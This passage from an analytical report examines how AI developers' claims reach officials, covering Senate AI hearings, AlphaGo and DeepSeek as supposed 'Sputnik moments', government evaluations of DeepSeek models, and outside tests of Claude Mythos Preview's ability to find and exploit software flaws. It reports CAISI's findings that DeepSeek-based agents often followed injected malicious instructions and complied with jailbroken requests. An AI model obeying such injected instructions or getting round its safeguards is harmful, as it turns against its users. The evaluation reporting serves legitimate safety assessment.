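The official transcripts do not support Leach's argument that the belief in inevitability stopped both Altman and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, from considering rules that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), which covers the hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. In his opening statement that day, Blumenthal called for compulsory testing, access for independent researchers, liability for harm, and bans on some extreme uses.

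Blumenthal's list in May did not include licensing. Ten weeks later, he opened the next hearing with a new list of potential rules that began with a licensing regime (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, second volume, 2024). He presented the list as building on the earlier hearing. This change is the best evidence in these two transcripts that a senator adopted a developer's proposal, although Blumenthal could have heard the idea from other people too. The licensing proposal did not become law, and in February 2026 Tanglis and O'Grady wrote that Congress had still failed to regulate AI "in any meaningful way".

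Regret about social media, which owed nothing to AI developers, also shaped the senators' beliefs. Axios (2023) reported that they received Altman warmly but did not want to botch AI policy as they had social media policy. It said they might change their tone as the technology's effects became clearer, as they had with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Hawley was willing to listen to developers' warnings but did not trust the companies that gave them. In July he pressed Amodei on how much of Anthropic Google owned, and said that control of AI by a handful of companies was "a huge, huge problem".

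### How a qualification disappears

Altman told the senators in May that OpenAI was building tools that "one day" could help with "humanity's biggest challenges, like climate change and curing cancer", but added that its "current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". In July, as Leach points out, Blumenthal said "there are enormously productive uses" and gave as examples curing cancer and developing technology to help stop climate change. He put Altman's two hopes into the present tense and left out the admission that current systems could not yet do either.

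Leach takes this as typical of how senators repeated the industry's claims. Blumenthal did drop the qualification, but Altman may not have been his source. Blumenthal had mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in May before Altman spoke, and earlier on the same July afternoon he had spoken of "potential for benefits in curing diseases". He evidently knew that these were hopes, and was speaking more loosely later in the hearing. People often do this in conversation, so a senator's choice of words is weak evidence of what the senator believes.

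Qualifications about danger disappear in the same way. Amodei told the July hearing that AI could already help with some steps in making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated to the systems he expected in "2 to 3 years" and saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps. Blumenthal had read the three witnesses' written testimony, and before Amodei spoke he told them that a number of them put the timeline at "2 years before we see" the most severe biological dangers. He added that it might be shorter. If he had Amodei in mind, he kept only the lower end of the range and turned a risk into an expected event, but another witness may have given the shorter figure.

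A developer can testify accurately, and officials may still come away believing a stronger claim than the developer made. A safety researcher who wants to know what officials took from a hearing should look at what those officials said weeks later, because the transcript of the developer's testimony may contain no errors.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials on its biological findings, and that all of them "found the results disquieting". This is a direct claim that a developer's evidence affected officials, but it comes from the developer itself, which was asking the same officials for a testing regime.

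### Two experiments on legislators

Researchers can isolate a developer's influence with an experiment that randomly assigns who receives which message. Transcripts don't allow this, because they also reflect everything else that senators have read and heard.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran such an experiment on American state legislatures. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some offices received a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received expert information with fact sheets. A control group received only a description of the think tank. Each of the three kinds of email came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics and social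 effects. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI.

Schiff and Schiff then measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. They conclude that narratives worked as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

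The result suggests that a good story can win a legislator's attention, which is useful to a developer with a milestone to announce, but it does not show that the story changes the legislator's mind. People also click on things they doubt, and in many offices an assistant may have done the clicking. In an article for a blog of the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff call narratives "at least as persuasive as expert information", but measuring persuasion would have required asking legislators what they thought. The percentages are also relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean about 13.

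The sender also matters, because OpenAI and Anthropic have products to sell and a think tank does not. Legislators might discount a developer's story because of that commercial interest, or give it more weight because the developer built the system and knows it best. The experiment also contrasted stories with facts, whereas developers supply both, such as expert information in a system card and a narrative in a chief executive's essay.

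Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, came closer to measuring belief. Lee surveyed state and local policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared policymakers across groups and also looked at how individuals changed their answers. Both methods showed that policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

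Lee's result is encouraging for independent assessors because it suggests that officials will listen to a correction. But Lee used findings that experts had already established. At a launch, experts have not yet reached agreement, and an official with little technical help may not be able to tell a settled finding from a confident announcement. If officials respond to whatever looks like expertise, they could be as open to a launch post as to its correction.

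### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A survey of local US officials happened to run both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and to 504 a year later.

| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
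|---|---|---|
| Want government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who want this | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who want this | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about six points between the two full surveys, so the changes in the overall figures need another explanation. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but the same months also brought GPT-4, chatbots from Microsoft and Google, new image generators and heavy press coverage, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

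Even if ChatGPT caused the change, OpenAI's account of it may not have. Officials who believed the developers' promises should have become more hopeful, but these officials became gloomier. They may have listened to the developers' warnings instead. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Or the officials may have tried ChatGPT and disliked it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for how much developers can influence opinion.

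The surveyed officials seem to have accepted the developers' case on innovation but not on health. In the two surveys combined, 62% thought AI would be good for American innovation. On health, where developers make some of their grandest promises, 55% expected AI to make people's physical health worse and only 25% expected it to improve. Most officials also expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), which are familiar complaints about earlier technology.

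Developers do not usually brief local officials, and 57% of these officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. A member of Congress or a minister with specialist staff could respond to a developer quite differently.

### A test of developers' accounts against independent ones

None of these studies compares officials who read a developer's account of a result with officials who read an independent account of it. Such an experiment could use GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI and ARC Prize both described accurately but with different impressions left on readers. One group of officials would read OpenAI's statement that the model saturates the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. A second group would read ARC Prize's report, which also gives the model's score under standard conditions,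 62.7%. A third would read both in random order, and a control group would read only that OpenAI had released a new model. Varying the order would show whether speaking first gives a developer an advantage.

Officials might react to who published an account as well as to what it says. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying the named source of the 99.9% figure, which would deceive no one because OpenAI and ARC Prize have both published it. If officials believed the figure more readily when it came from ARC Prize, they would be allowing for OpenAI's stake in it.

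The questions should have answers that can be checked. Officials could estimate, before and after reading, how the model would score under the same conditions as its competitors, or how likely it is to finish a particular piece of office work without help. They could then say whether they favour compulsory testing, and answer again a month later to show whether any change had lasted. The aim would be to learn which account leaves officials with more accurate beliefs, since an account that only made them more sceptical could lead them to underrate the model.

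Such a study is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, such as 50% versus 60%, researchers need roughly 390 people in each, or about 1,600 for four groups. Penta Group surveyed more federal policymakers and staff than that, and Schiff and Schiff wrote to more than four times as many offices, although only some of those offices would agree to take part. Timing would be harder, because the researchers would have to start within days of a launch, before most officials had read about the result elsewhere.

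A study using face-to-face briefings would need fewer people. Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, described one such study in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. Researchers could do the same with 16 AI milestones, preparing a developer's version and an independent version of each briefing.

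Using many milestones would also guard against the peculiarities of a single launch. The set should include some results the developer overstated, some it described correctly and some it understated. If officials discounted them all equally, they would be responding to the company's name rather than the quality of its evidence.

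## Did AlphaGo and DeepSeek change national policy?

AlphaGo and DeepSeek probably hastened policies that governments were already preparing, but there is little evidence that either caused a national policy. Commentators often make the stronger claim by calling each a "Sputnik moment", a comparison to the Soviet satellite launch of October 1957 that implies a rival's success shocked a government into action. The United States created NASA and spent heavily on science teaching after Sputnik. But the White House had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, so even Sputnik sped up an existing project.

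### Two professors and a book

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its target for 2020 was a core AI industry with an output of 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion). Ding (2018) calculated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that this would be a tenfold increase in three years.

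According to the Sputnik story, China adopted this plan because AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. Much of the evidence comes from two professors who advised the government and spoke anonymously to the *New York Times*. Mozur and Markoff (2017) cited them in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* on 27 May, the week of Ke's defeat. The professors described a national programme that the government had not yet announced and expected it to cost billions of dollars.

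In that article, Mozur and Markoff attributed AlphaGo's influence to "several Chinese professors" and named one of them, Zha Hongbin of Peking University. Zha said that after AlphaGo "the content of government discussions got much wider and more concrete". His statement is some of the best testimony for the Sputnik story because it comes from a named source. But his claim is modest, since it implies that the discussions had already begun.

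The claim became stronger as other writers repeated it. In July, Quartz relayed a new *Times* report in which two unnamed advisers, apparently the same pair, said the Go defeats had "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Two weeks later, The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) turned the pair's account into a claim that the games had "galvanized the country's politicians". In March 2018, Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) described the victories as Sputnik moments that "led to" China's declaration of a race with the United States. Ding also cites the two professors. Someone who read all four publications might think the claim had four separate sources, but it had only one.

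The other main source is the book *AI Superpowers* (2018), in which Kai-Fu Lee writes that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and that "overnight, China plunged into an artificial-intelligence fever". He admits that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik, but points out that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke lost. The dates are right, but two months is a very short time to conceive, draft and approve a thirteen-year national plan.

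American policy institutes also repeated the story. The Belfer Center at Harvard called the first match "a jolt as dramatic as" Sputnik's launch. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that China learned from AlphaGo that it was behind the West, and that its national strategy followed "only a year later".

### What China was already doing

Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. He found that the plan formalised work that companies, ministries and local governments had already begun. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. The State Council also reused a method from 2006, when it had launched sixteen "megaprojects", large state programmes for priority technologies.

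Industry leaders had also asked for a national programme before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. *China's AI Agenda Advances*, Elsa Kania's article in The Diplomat, describes a 2015 proposal by Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu. Under Li's "China Brain" plan, the state would invest heavily in AI and support companies that built shared platforms. Li also welcomed military funding. Kania, an analyst of Chinese defence technology, notes that Li's proposal resembles the 2017 plan, which she thinks Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may have helped to shape.

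Most of the dates below come from Kania and Ding. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy, gives exact dates for two of the government plans.

| Date | Event | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Robin Li proposes "China Brain" | The idea of a national programme came before AlphaGo |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, and Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" reach their peak for the year | The public noticed, which is not yet a policy |
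| April 2016 | Military thinkers hold a workshop on what the match means for command decisions | A direct response to AlphaGo, though only a workshop |
| April–May 2016 | Ministries issue a robotics plan (27 April) and a three-year AI plan | Probably too soon after the match for it to have prompted them |
| July 2016 | Central authorities approve the drafting of a national AI plan | AlphaGo may have hastened the decision, but the draft built on earlier research |
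| July–August 2016 | The State Council's new science plan (28 July) includes fifteen megaprojects, none devoted to AI | Four months after the match, AI still lacked top priority |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three AI reports | A rival explanation for the plan's contents |
| February or May 2017 | The government adds AI as a sixteenth megaproject | AI rose in priority after both AlphaGo and the American reports |
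| Late May 2017 | Ke Jie loses, while the *Times* reports that a plan is in preparation | Ke's defeat cannot explain the decision to draft it |
| July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan on the 8th and releases it on the 20th | Six weeks after Ke's defeat left time for revisions at most |

Ding dates the sixteenth megaproject to February 2017 and Kania to May, perhaps because one means the decision and the other its announcement.

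The approval in July 2016 is the most important step. It came four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, a timing consistent with the match having moved AI up the agenda. But the drafters built on research that Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had already led. Kania concludes that AlphaGo's victory appears to have catalysed the decision "in part", which seems right. To say more, a historian would need Pan's papers from before March 2016, or minutes of the meetings at which officials decided to proceed.

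The plan itself gives other reasons. In DigiChina's English text, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the opening section on China's strategic situation refers to other countries' AI strategies, slowing growth, an ageing population and China's existing programmes, but never mentions Go. The omission is only weak evidence that AlphaGo did not matter, because a Chinese government document would be unlikely to credit a program owned by Google. The reference to foreign strategies is more informative, since Ding reports that analysts saw similarities between the plan and the three American reports.

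Bureaucratic rivalry is another possible explanation for China's 2017 AI plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) argues that the science ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. The three-year plan of May 2016 had given four agencies responsibility for AI, but the 2017 plan put a new office inside the science ministry. The ministry would have wanted a national AI plan even without AlphaGo's victory, although the victory gave it a good argument for one.

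### Who gains from the Sputnik story

Kai-Fu Lee had money at stake. He watched Ke's match from the Beijing office of his own venture-capital fund, which was investing in AI companies in China and the United States. In January 2018 he also became head of a new AI research institute in Beijing. A story about a whole country starting to take AI seriously makes such companies look like good investments. But his work also gave him an unusually good view of how Chinese founders and investors reacted, so his account of their reactions deserves more trust than his suggestion about why the State Council acted.

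The advisers gained importance if their plan answered a national emergency. American advocates of research funding gained as well. Mozur and Markoff contrasted China's spending with a White House proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget for intelligent systems by 10%. *This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng, 2023) uses policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities to argue that international investors and the Chinese state converge in how they talk about AI. If so, the story could spread without anyone coordinating it.

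Hassabis had presented AlphaGo as a step towards tools for science. Other people turned it into a contest between nations, so DeepMind did not need to promote the Sputnik story.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and science benchmarks, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (word fragments), compared with $60 for o1-preview.

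The claim that caused the most alarm was that V3, the base model from which DeepSeek built R1, cost $5.576 million to train. DeepSeek calculated this figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

Outsiders could partly check the reported number of chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Spread over the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training stage, this is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or about a third of the H800's top speed at 16-bit precision. That rate is normal for a large training run, so DeepSeek's figure is plausible, though the calculation cannot prove that it is true.

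DeepSeek also stated that the figure left out earlier research and trial runs on the model's design and data. It also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that training's reinforcement-learning stage, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, at about $294,000. The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating one successful run, but it greatly understates what DeepSeek spent learning how to do it.

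How cheap DeepSeek looked depended on the comparison. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites outside estimates of $79 million in computing costs for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Like DeepSeek's figure, these are for training runs, so they make a fairer comparison than an American developer's whole budget. But GPT-4 was nearly two years older than R1, and training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Taboga also notes that DeepSeek's evidence of low cost was "mostly self-reported" and that later analyses raised doubts about it.

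Between 24 and 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. Investors reasoned that if good models were so cheap to train, developers would buy fewer chips. The cost figure had been public for a month by then, so R1's success and the attention it drew were the bigger news. Taboga warns against treating the fall as a measured effect of R1, because companies were also reporting their earnings that week. The investors' forecast was wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

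### How Washington used R1

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and several policymakers and pundits called it a Sputnik moment. On 8 April 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". A witness from the free-market R Street Institute told the subcommittee that Trump was right and proposed an eight-part agenda for beating China. The agenda included support for open-source AI, competitive energy markets, and either a pause on state AI laws or a national framework to override them. None of these proposals depends on whether DeepSeek spent $6 million or $600 million. The witness left the hearing believing that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress.

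American policy on AI and China predated R1. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with those rules. On 23 January 2025, before the market fell, Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan. DeepSeek therefore cannot explain the decision to have a plan, although it may explain some of the contents. The plan, published in July, included an instruction for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, to evaluate advanced Chinese models. That specific instruction is easier to connect with DeepSeek than the plan as a whole.

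### What CAISI found

CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them, and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less to use, on average, for similar performance.

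The differences in security were larger. CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

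These results do not refute DeepSeek's January claims. CAISI measured the cost of using the models, not of training them. It also compared R1 with models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than six months after R1, so the tests cannot show whether R1 matched o1 when DeepSeek released it. They do show that by September an official could no longer assume that DeepSeek was the cheaper choice.

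CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it is part of a government that wants American companies to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An official should use CAISI's measurements but treat Lutnick's summary as another account from an interested party. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, which fits poorly with Lutnick's claim of dominance.

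NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, compared DeepSeek's own account with outside tests. DeepSeek's published results suggested that the model, released in April, was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference.

| Benchmark | In DeepSeek's report? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
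|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, non-public set) | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, non-public) | No | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 32% | 46% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, so the problem was not a false number. It had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored 800 points and Opus 4.6 scored 999. That gap of about 200 points means Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance.

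CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This finding makes CAISI's tests more credible, since Lutnick had presented the earlier evaluation as a victory. It also shows how quickly a finding about price goes out of date.

### From Sputnik to Huawei

Washington's strongest measures came long after R1. In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models but made no startling claim about cost. K3 revived a debate inside the Trump administration about limiting access to Chinese models, according to Axios reporting relayed in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have blocked American access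 to their technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the department had not done so by mid-October 2026.

Congress and the administration took narrower steps. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China discussed the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban came 21 months after R1's release, but a shock that works like Sputnik should produce its main effects sooner.

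By November the analogy had changed as well. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions. This analogy implies finding the foreign product and replacing it, rather than spending more to catch up, as a Sputnik moment would. Officials who accept either analogy have gone a long way towards choosing a policy before they look at any test results.

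The committees also found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers call this distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If DeepSeek did this, its $5.6 million figure would also leave out what American developers spent on the models it copied from. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga describes such claims as contested and unadjudicated. Anthropic has the records but competes with these companies, so its accusation, like DeepSeek's cost figure, is self-reported evidence.

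### Hastening a policy or causing it

A milestone caused a policy only if the government would not have adopted the policy without it. The evidence doesn't show this in either case. China had a research group, an industry proposal and several ministries' plans to work from, and the United States had chip controls and an order for an action plan. The evidence supports smaller effects. AlphaGo probably brought forward the decision to draft a policy, and it prompted a military workshop. DeepSeek prompted a hearing devoted to it, probably led to an official testing programme for Chinese models, and gave advocates a new argument for measures they wanted anyway.

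Speeding up a policy can still matter a great deal. Adopting a national AI plan a year earlier can affect which companies receive money and which rules come first, and an alarmed legislature may skip objections it would normally hear. When someone tells an official that a new milestone makes a particular law necessary, the official can ask when that person first proposed it. If the proposal is older than the milestone, the official should judge it on its original reasons and whatever the new evidence adds.

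## What did outside tests show about Claude Mythos Preview?

Outside tests confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks, but left it unclear how much better it was at finding the flaws. An attacker needs both abilities, and Anthropic announced them together, so people with evidence about only one often argued about the model as a whole.

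### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first, and offered them up to $100 million of free use.

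Anthropic gave three examples, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several Linux flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The FFmpeg example is evidence only about finding flaws, because Anthropic's researchers thought that flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

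Those researchers published the technical evidence on the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test of only the second ability, turning known flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model, had found a set of flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks.

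Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims would be hard for outsiders to verify. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers instead published digital fingerprints of some findings. Once Anthropic reveals a flaw, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but not to judge how serious it is. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, searched the public catalogue of known flaws in April and found only one entry explicitly credited to Project Glasswing.

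### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI had access to the model and ran its own tests instead of relying on Anthropic's examples. It reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests are short challenges in which a model breaks into a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any challenge before April 2025.

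Each of those challenges tests a narrow skill, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. AISI therefore also uses simulated networks called "ranges". One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

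AISI later received a newer version of the model. It published the results for that version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Range | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

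Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence, so the first row alone does not show that the newer version was better. The second row is further evidence that it was, because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

AISI warned that its test ranges are easier than real targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it network access. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

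Mythos Preview may also be more capable than the tests showed. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. An attacker willing to pay for more computing might get further.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence on 11 June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks, into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, scoring in April roughly what the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

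The 90% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend, so the jump could have been modest or more than a year's progress. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1 to 5 months and overlaps slightly with that range, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at building attacks.

Epoch AI did the calculation independently, but many of the scores came from others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic created one of the benchmarks, on which Mythos Preview scored 100%, and supported two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that contributed much of the model's lead. This does not make the scores wrong, but it makes AISI's results an important check. AISI built its own ranges and ran the tests itself, and its results support the same conclusion.

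The outside evidence is strongest for the model's ability to build attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability had concerned them most in internal testing and was one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

### Was it better at finding flaws?

After the April announcement, organisations began publishing far more flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, partly because of Anthropic's $100 million in free use. Companies that search much harder will find more flaws, even with an older model.

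A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same budget and code. Epoch AI found no public benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models' ability to find flaws in source code. The closest it found was a private Anthropic test that also measures the ability to build attacks. On that test, Mythos Preview crashed the target program or went further 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. That gain is clear, but much smaller than the jump from 2 working attacks to 181.

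Anthropic's partners were enthusiastic about Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in total. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

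These companies know their own software, so their reports deserve some weight. But they received free use of the model, and Epoch AI cautions against treating them as neutral. Some details in their reports are also less flattering to Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated it on par with elite security researchers but said it had revealed no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

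AISLE, a start-up with its own AI tool for finding software flaws, claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. This weakens the idea that only Mythos Preview could have found them. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has singled out is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

### One flaw in curl

The best-known evidence against Anthropic came from curl, a free program for transferring data installed on billions of devices. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the developers a report listing five "confirmed" flaws. The curl team spent hours checking them and found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real flaw of low severity.

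In *curl up 2026 summary*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), concluded that the excitement about Claude Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He added that curl was only one program and that the model might do better on others. He also thought that all modern AI models were good at finding flaws, and that any project that had not yet used them would probably find a huge number by doing so.

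Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier models had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found there. That may be true, but the code still had many flaws. In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026. In May he had expected about thirty by the middle of the year, so the team must have confirmed most of the 81 after the Mythos scan. A few may be in newer code, but the scan probably missed many that were already there. The curl case is therefore stronger evidence against Mythos Preview than it first seemed, at least for a single scan that someone else ran.

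### How many flaws were fixed

Anthropic also used its models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. Anthropic publishes the results on a dashboard and in a ledger of individual findings (Anthropic, 2026). The figures below are as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
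| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

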